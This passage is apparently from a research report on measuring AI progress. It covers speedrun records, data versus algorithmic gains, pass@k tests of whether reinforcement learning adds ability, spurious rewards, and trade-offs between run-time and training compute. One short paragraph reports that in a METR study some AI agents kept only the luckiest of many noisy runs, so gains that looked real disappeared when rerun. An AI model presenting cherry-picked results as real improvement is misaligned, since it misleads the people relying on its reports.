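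Most of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations behind each record and found that better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1×. Jordan's figures fit this estimate. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of text needed had fallen 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. The baseline software was already fast, which left little room for engineering gains similar to those developers had made before 2024.

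The speedrun's baseline run used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, close to the scale of the factorial study. Both projects started from GPT-2's recipe and held the text fixed, but the gain was about 30× in the speedrun and 3.7× in the factorial study. Part of the difference comes from the baselines. The factorial study retuned GPT-2's learning rate before making any comparisons, while in the speedrun a better learning rate and a newer position encoding cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4. Contestants also had the Muon optimiser, and they tuned everything to one model size and one target, whereas OLMo 2's developers needed a recipe for much larger models.

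Dividing the 31× among kinds of improvement takes a lot of judgement. Gundlach asked Claude to assign each record to the one category that fit it best, spot-checked the results, and found that architecture contributed most. But many records contain several changes. The fifth, which cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, combined a new activation function, a new normalisation, different starting weights and padding of the embedding tables. Even a single change can fit more than one category. Record 12 cut the time by 30% by replacing the attention method. This changed which earlier tokens the model could attend to, which is a change in architecture, but METR describes it as essentially a move to a new software library.

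The rules also don't fully separate recipe from data. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists "document alignment" among the machine-learning improvements. At every step, this technique gives each chip the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents. The dataset is the same, but the model sees a different selection of its text.

Some of the gains are probably specific to the contest. Jordan accepts that a few of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. When he applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 at 2.5 times lower cost than the baseline, while the small model by then trained at least 3.4 times as fast as its own baseline. Gundlach compared the speedrun's rate of progress, which implies a gain of 6.77× from 2019 to 2023, with retraining experiments he had run with colleagues, which predict only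 2.85×. He thinks over-optimisation for the benchmark explains some of the gap, though the experiments may also have missed some innovations.

Noise can look like progress too. METR (2026) later had AI agents try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. All the agents appeared to succeed, but when METR reran the agents' final programs, the gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. The agents had kept the luckiest of many noisy runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than in their best runs.

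### The dispute over data and algorithms

Many forecasters call all progress that doesn't come from compute algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2025 that this label is misleading because much of that progress comes from better data. His main example compares two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. In his view, they have nearly identical architectures and training set-ups, but Qwen3 performs vastly better because its developers trained it on more text, and that text was much closer to the tasks used to test models.

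Millidge uses "high-quality data" to mean data that match those tasks. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He expects Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. He also points to two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories.

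The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 can't establish the size of the effect, because Qwen3's larger dataset also means more training compute per parameter, and the two models differ in what their developers did after pretraining. Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence and proposed a proper test: train models with 2022 and 2025 recipes on 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets mattered more. In the factorial study, which was very close to this test, data did matter more than recipes, at least for small models and easy benchmarks. The study didn't cover the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge considers so important, since most of its corpora were selected from the same archive of web pages.

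Readers also cited the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Some thought the experiments supported Millidge, because most algorithms produced only small gains. Others thought they showed that data could have contributed little, because the first version of the paper left only a factor of about 3 of Ho and colleagues' 22,000× unexplained. The paper's figure for data, at most 3×, comes from other studies, and Gundlach and colleagues considered it too uncertain to include in their total.

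Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, rejected both readings. The paper defines efficiency by loss and does not try to explain the broader growth of capabilities or claim that data must fill the remaining gap. In Fogelson's view, many specific changes have produced many specific differences in what models can do, and it is hard to measure them all in the same units. The 22,000× estimate has the same limitation, because Ho and colleagues also based it on models' predictions of text. A corpus full of worked mathematics problems could greatly improve a model's mathematics while barely changing its loss on ordinary web pages. Data could therefore contribute little to loss but a lot to benchmark scores.

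Gundlach takes a position between the two. He estimates that changes in data made the training of GPT-2-sized models about 10 times as efficient, close to the factorial study's 12.0×. Adding this to the speedrun's gains raises the annual rate from 1.6× to about 2.2×. But he attributes much of the 10× to how developers use data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while later developers gathered enough text to go through it once and chose a better balance between text and model size. Gundlach suspects that better text, with the amount held fixed, contributed only 2× to 4×. The newer text may also resemble the questions in HellaSwag, the benchmark behind these estimates, which would inflate even that figure. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

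The factorial study is evidence against part of this account. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. Repeated text should therefore have put the 2019 corpus at very little disadvantage, and the experimenters chose a good model size for every corpus. Differences in the text itself must then account for most of the 12.0×, which is well above Gundlach's 2× to 4×.

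His suspicion about the benchmark is harder to dismiss. UltraFineWeb's filter selects text for its effect on model performance, so models trained on such a corpus may do well on OLMES partly because the text resembles the tests its makers used. Millidge sees that resemblance as a large part of what better data means, but it would make the 12.0× an overestimate for a forecaster who wants to predict performance on tasks that have no benchmark yet. Scoring the same models on a wider range of tests, including some that appeared after the corpora, would help measure how much of the gain carries over.

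## Testing whether post-training adds ability or draws out the base model's

Experiments on data and recipes mostly concern pretraining. Post-training, meaning all the training that comes afterwards, can raise a model's score without adding a new ability, which makes the gain hard to attribute. Suppose a base model solves a mathematics problem in one attempt out of ten, and in nine out of ten after reinforcement learning. Its score on that problem has risen by 80 percentage points, but the base model could already find the solution.

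Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only draws out the base model's matters to forecasters. If it only makes the model more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve, its gains will run out once the model solves all of them reliably, and further progress will need a better base model. Reinforcement learning can certainly add ability, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random weights. The dispute is over whether it does so in language models, which already know a great deal when reinforcement learning begins.

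### Pass@k

Researchers test this by giving the base model more attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

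1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one answer in four is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate is 50%.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 20%. Training raises the probability to 62.5% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20.

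| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 78% |
| 8 | 83% | 80% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 80% |

The trained model is far better for a user who takes the first answer, but the base model overtakes it when each gets eight attempts. Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which answer was correct, so it measures what a model can produce but is a poor measure of how useful the model is.

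### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. The mathematics tests covered six benchmarks and used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests on coding and on problems with pictures started from models that had already had some fine-tuning. The largest k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was 128 on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two small competition sets.

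The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed one training run on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

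| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell another 4.4.

The training algorithm partly explains this. GRPO, the most common choice, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time, so the model learns mostly from problems it can already solve fairly often. Learning by imitating another model's answers does not have this limit. A Qwen model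 trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its base model at every value of k tested.

### Lucky guesses, token limits and longer training

One objection is that a model can score well by luck when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had solved 25 such questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On AIME the counts were five out of six and four out of six, too few to settle much. The coding results are stronger evidence against luck, because the curves behaved similarly there and a program is very unlikely to pass a whole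 set of tests by chance.

However, many of the crossings may be noise. Chen Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026) required statistical evidence that a trained model was ahead of its base model at some small k and behind it at a larger one. Four of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues had used visibly crossed, at k between 25 and 74. Only one of the four met the standard, and none did after correcting for the number of tests.

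The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossing, because an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, hit the limit on 12.2% of its answers, while its starting model did so on 30.6%. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens, with statistical support.

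Others argue that the training runs were too short. ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long reinforcement-learning run and reported that this expanded the set of problems the model could solve. Chen Yang tested ProRL's model on 1,060 competition problems at the 32,000-token limit. The longer training didn't prevent a crossing, since the model led its starting model by 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.1 points at k = 128. DeepScaleR showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a crossing, however, as two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss and one of them stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 128.

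The deficit at large k came from a small minority of problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME questions 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of problems the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. A model can therefore do worse at large k even if it has improved on most hard problems.

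A study of 20 released models divides the gain in pass@1 itself. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, starts from

pass@1 = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are correct

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, and training raises these figures to 90% and 72%. Pass@1 rises from 42% to about 65%, nearly all because the model finishes more answers within the token limit. In the study, finishing accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Most of the models had trained at limits that gave the starting model enough room to finish its answers, and at those limits the gain on physics problems came mainly from reliability, which added 3.2 points on average, compared with 0.2 for finishing.

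Yang also measured "reach", the trained model's score on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets, and some of this could be luck because eight attempts are few. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang drew more answers or read the solutions. But all 20 trained models started from models that already reasoned at length, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning on a raw base model.

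### Evidence that training adds something

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharpening the base model's probabilities works as well as reinforcement learning, as it should if reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sharpening brought no gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of reinforcement learning's gain.

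They then let the base model write the answer, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, for a score of 18.4%. Using the base model's first choice at those points gave only 14.7%. Training had thus changed a few important token choices, and the base model could write the rest of the solution.

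Whether reinforcement learning adds ability may also depend on when it starts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

The strongest case for added ability comes from tasks with many steps. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied models that use tools over several rounds and found that the trained model's lead widened as k grew, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data narrowed the range of tasks the model could solve, so the new data alone can't explain the improvement. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that in factual recall, however, the trained models'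 lead shrank steadily as k approached 256, as one would expect if training makes stored facts easier to retrieve without adding new ones.

Long tasks could differ because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time finishes about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model finishes 12% of the time. The base model would need about 730,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, so no practical pass@k test would detect the ability. For a forecaster, the trained model can do something new, even though one could say the ability was there all along because the base model could already do each step. Pass@k can't distinguish an absent ability from an extremely rare one, and the distinction matters less in practice as tasks get longer.

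The largest recent runs are on tasks of this kind. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its trillion-parameter model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), and the model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. These scores are averages over three attempts, so they don't show whether the earlier model would have caught up if given hundreds of attempts. Xiaomi had also prepared the model with examples of agents at work, so that it would have more successful paths to discover during reinforcement learning. That preparation may account for some of the 14.2-point gain.

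### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gain from training depends on the reward being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, using worse and worse rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
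|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse.

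Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Without that training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same opening lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 21.6 points.

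Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each update may change a token's probability. On average, clipping favours tokens that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards no longer brought a consistent gain.

These results undermine any claim that rests on a single base model. A new reward scheme that gains 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and is tested on no other model, has done no better than rewarding answers at random. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods that use very little information about correct answers, and found that the gains on Qwen models often failed to appear in other model families.

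Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 could do so for only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with bad rewards prompts the model to retrieve stored answers.

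The original experiment's results are also consistent with contamination. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Contamination would also inflate the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers, since that training can bring out memorised answers too. According to the review, the cause is unsettled because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping, and one found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family.

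### Seeds, prompts and weak baselines

Ordinary noise can be as large as reported gains. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 random seeds each, changing nothing else. Pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The variation was greatest on small tests such as AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8.

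Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models under the same conditions, using ten seeds on the small benchmarks. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points over their starting model, but in the new tests they found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from the same starting model, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks. Its score rose from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

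Reinforcement learning on base models did better, but often only on older questions. Oat-Zero, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Gains from imitation held up better on the newer questions. OpenThinker, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored about 18 points higher than its starting model on both exams.

A poor prompt can make the starting model look weak. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than official or standardised tests gave. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

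For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the apparent gain from post-training depends heavily on how the base model is tested. Shao and colleagues measured the base model at 49.4% on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3%. Shao and colleagues reported gains of 29.1 points from training with correct rewards and 21.4 from training with random rewards. Against the higher baseline, those gains shrink to 14.2 and 6.5 points. The smaller figures are rough because the two groups used different prompts and settings, and the trained models might also have scored higher under Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup. But the model is very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to Shao and colleagues' experiment, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised its score by 19.4 points with no training.

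### What a sound comparison needs

To show that a post-training method adds ability, researchers need to rule out these other explanations:

- They should train several base models from different families. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a base model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its score after reinforcement learning, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.99. A method tested on one strong base can easily get credit for the base's quality.
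- The untrained model needs a prompt, temperature and answer format that suit it, and enough tokens to finish. A second training run with random rewards is a useful control, much like a placebo. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such runs to estimate how much performance training can bring out without any information about correctness.
- Both models should get equal sampling budgets, in tokens as well as attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model wrote 6,504 tokens per answer and the base model 3,248, a run-time cost that pass@k ignores. For the same number of tokens, the base model could have made two attempts for each of the trained model's.
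- Small tests need at least ten seeds, by Hochlehnert and colleagues' standard, but more questions help more than more samples per question. Chen Yang calculates that about a million answers, spread over 4,000 problems, would detect DeepScaleR's loss at large k 88% of the time. The same number spread over 1,000 problems would detect it only 49% of the time.
- The test questions should date from after the training data of every model in the comparison, including any teacher model. Old questions can reward a method for bringing out memorised answers, and even a high pass@k on them may only mean that the base model had seen the solutions.

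## Measuring what extra computation at run time contributes

To measure what run-time computation contributes, researchers keep the model fixed and change only how much it computes. The same weights can score very differently with more tokens or more attempts, so equal token budgets matter when comparing different models.

### Budget curves

A budget curve plots a model's performance against the cost of each answer. The experiment has four steps:

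1. Freeze the weights, so that nothing the model learns between measurements can affect the result.
2. Choose a way to spend more, such as longer reasoning, more samples, a wider search or more calls to tools. If the model produces several answers, fix the rule that picks one and include its cost.
3. Run the same questions at budgets that rise by a constant factor, and record how much the model used, since it may stop before the limit.
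4. Repeat this for the older model, then compare the two at equal budgets and at each one's best.

Here is a made-up result:

| Tokens per answer | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| 100,000 | 46% | 72% | 26 points |

If one developer published the old model's score at 1,000 tokens and another published the new model's score at 100,000, readers would see a gain of 32 points. A user who can afford only 1,000 tokens per answer would gain only 4 points. Real budgets can be very large. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

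Tokens are a fair unit for comparing two versions of the same model, but a token from a model ten times as large takes about ten times as many operations. Models of different sizes can be compared by how much money they take to run, although prices include the seller's profit or loss.

Budget curves usually plot computation on a logarithmic axis, which can make gains look easy even when they take far more computation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such a chart makes it hard to tell the scaling of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from brute force. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once (pass@k) is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and nearly 100% in 1,000. This looks like a steep climb on a logarithmic axis, but the model is only guessing more often. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training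 Compute Thresholds* finds that real models also have diminishing returns, and that their performance levels off past a certain number of tokens.

### Trading training compute for run-time compute

If more training and more run-time computation can both raise a score, we can measure how much of one substitutes for the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes by self-play with search, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. All the networks trained with a search of 64 nodes per move. Jones then had some of the snapshots play, without further training, using searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. Each snapshot's Elo rating followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew.

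Comparing snapshots that reached the same Elo on a 9-by-9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much run-time compute. Since log 15 is about 1.18, the rate for a fixed level of play is

run-time compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

A hundredfold increase in training compute replaces a 225-fold increase at run time. This substitution stops once the search is down to a single node. Jones had not expected one kind of compute to substitute for the other so easily. Jones suggests that it does because run-time search has to improve play only in the current case, whereas training has to improve it over the whole range of cases.

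Whether extra training or extra run-time computation uses less compute in total depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a language model followed Jones's rate, took 10^25 FLOP to train and used 10^14 FLOP per answer. Ten times the training compute would add 9 × 10^25 FLOP once, while fifteen times the run-time compute would add 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP to every answer. More training would use less compute in total once the model had given about 64 billion answers.

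In language models the rate varies with the method. A 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues was the first to apply compute-equivalent gain broadly to techniques used after the original training. It covered tools, prompting, agent programs, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they required typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Some added no compute per answer, while others multiplied it by 100 or more. The last column below is calculated from three of the survey's estimates, using the same kind of formula as for Hex.

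| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer | Run-time increase that replaces 10× training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | 10× | at most 11× |
| A second model rates 100 solutions and picks one | over 26 | 200× | at most 42× |
| An agent that searches over attempts at coding tasks | over 10 | about 80× | at most 80× |

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took scores from papers that used different benchmarks. They also did not settle how the gains would change with scale or how much the techniques would add when combined.

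The survey predates models trained to reason at length. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, so later studies have had to separate the effect of that training from the effect of longer answers.

### Splitting the gain of a reasoning model

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (Epoch AI, 2025), estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models. It used an S-shaped curve fitted to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 scored about as well as GPT-4o was estimated to score with 9 times the training compute. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10,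 and those for OpenAI's models were broadly similar. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with extended thinking switched off, which let Ho and Berg divide its gain between training and extended thinking. They assumed that the model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. On a logarithmic scale, about half the gain remained with thinking off, so training and thinking each had an effect equivalent to about three times the compute. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

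Toby Ord of the University of Oxford corrected for this with the same data and the same pair of models. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths. The line gives an estimate of what the model would score if it wrote only as many tokens as the older one. If B is the older model's score, R is the reasoning model's, and b₀ and b₁ are the short and long budgets, then

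R(b₁) − B(b₀) = [R(b₀) − B(b₀)] + [R(b₁) − R(b₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from using the same number of tokens better, and the second is the gain from using more of them.

| Benchmark | Better use of the same tokens | More tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
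| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The straight trend line is least reliable on Mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero and scores can't fall below zero. Ord also tried S-shaped curves there, and more tokens still accounted for most of the gain. A bigger limitation is that all three rows come from one pair of models made by one company.

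### Whether training or tokens should get the credit

The main objection to Ord's shares is that the extra tokens would have been much less useful without the training. In the made-up table above, Ord's method credits 4 of the 32 points gained to training and 28 to more tokens, so tokens get 88% of the gain. If an analyst instead raises the token budget first, the old model gains only 6 points from a hundredfold increase, and the new weights then add 26, so training gets 81%.

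Ord agrees that training taught the model to use the longer reasoning productively, and suggests in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this may be the most important legacy of reinforcement learning in language models. The shares therefore measure how much of the gain requires extra computation for every answer. They don't show that the older model could have gained as much from more tokens. Testing that would mean giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 times as many tokens, for example by taking a majority vote over 30 answers. If its score barely rose, most of the gain in Ord's "more tokens" column would depend on training.

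Ord also compares the returns to reinforcement-learning compute and run-time compute. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of accuracy on AIME problems against each kind of compute, both covering about a hundredfold range. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with run-time compute but only from about 33% to 66% with reinforcement-learning compute. At those rates, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the run-time compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. A later OpenAI chart for o1 and o3 is consistent with this, as accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% when reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

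Scaling up reinforcement learning initially took little extra compute relative to its benefits, because it started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would now require a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

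Ord reaches the factor of a million by combining two conversion rates. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord treats 100 times the pretraining compute as worth 1,000 times the run-time compute, then squares the 1,000 to convert it into reinforcement-learning compute. Jones's measured rate gives 225 instead of 1,000, and squaring that gives about 50,000, which is still a huge increase but a twentieth of Ord's figure. Jones measured the rate on the board game Hex, so it may not apply to language models.

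Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the evidence on reinforcement learning is limited, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with more run-time compute, adding that compute often seems cheaper than doing more reinforcement learning. But it argues that reinforcement learning also enables models to do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of run-time compute. For those tasks, there is no exchange rate between run-time compute and reinforcement learning to measure.

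Later progress only weakly supports Ord's pessimism about reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability before cheap scaling ended. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Developers may have sustained this rise with more run-time compute or better base models, so it doesn't refute Ord's exchange rate. But any slowdown in reinforcement learning has not yet slowed overall progress in the best models.

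Cost per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring run-time cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same work. Suppose one model does a one-hour job for $2 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does an eight-hour job for $16 that a person would do for $800. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but both models cost 2% of the human price. Redwood Research would not call this inference scaling, because the same kind of progress could continue without making AI labour less competitive. It reserves the term for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost, and suspects that most progress in 2025 was not of this kind. Ord accepts that costs and task lengths could grow together harmlessly, but worries about the case in which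 costs grow faster than task lengths. An analyst can check which is happening by dividing each model's cost by the human cost before drawing the budget curve.

### The falling price of a given performance

Progress can also be measured by the price of reaching a fixed score. A budget curve shows how one model's score changes with spending, whereas a price study tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured this price for Epoch AI on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 it has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

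According to a summary of Roodman and Bye's 2026 study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for about 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that companies charge a premium for a new level until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall doesn't come from better technology. A reader of the summary argued that some low prices may instead be subsidies, because AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money.

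Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · (performance) + β₂ · (time)

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model that writes more tokens counts as more expensive. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly price change for a fixed performance. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

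They then repeated the calculation for open-weight models alone. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Finally, they divided out the improvement in hardware. The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach a fixed score.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
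| Open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Gundlach and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithmic progress of about 3× a year, a term they define to include better data. On Mock AIME, removing closed models cuts the rate by more than half. They attribute that difference to competition, but efficiency may also have improved faster in closed models than in open ones.

The hardware step contains a small error. The source they cite reports that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3, but they treated this as a 30% fall in cost and divided by 1.43. A newer Epoch AI estimate puts the improvement at 49% a year. For GPQA Diamond, dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5× and dividing by 1.49 gives 3.1×. This difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which runs from 1.5× to 6.8×.

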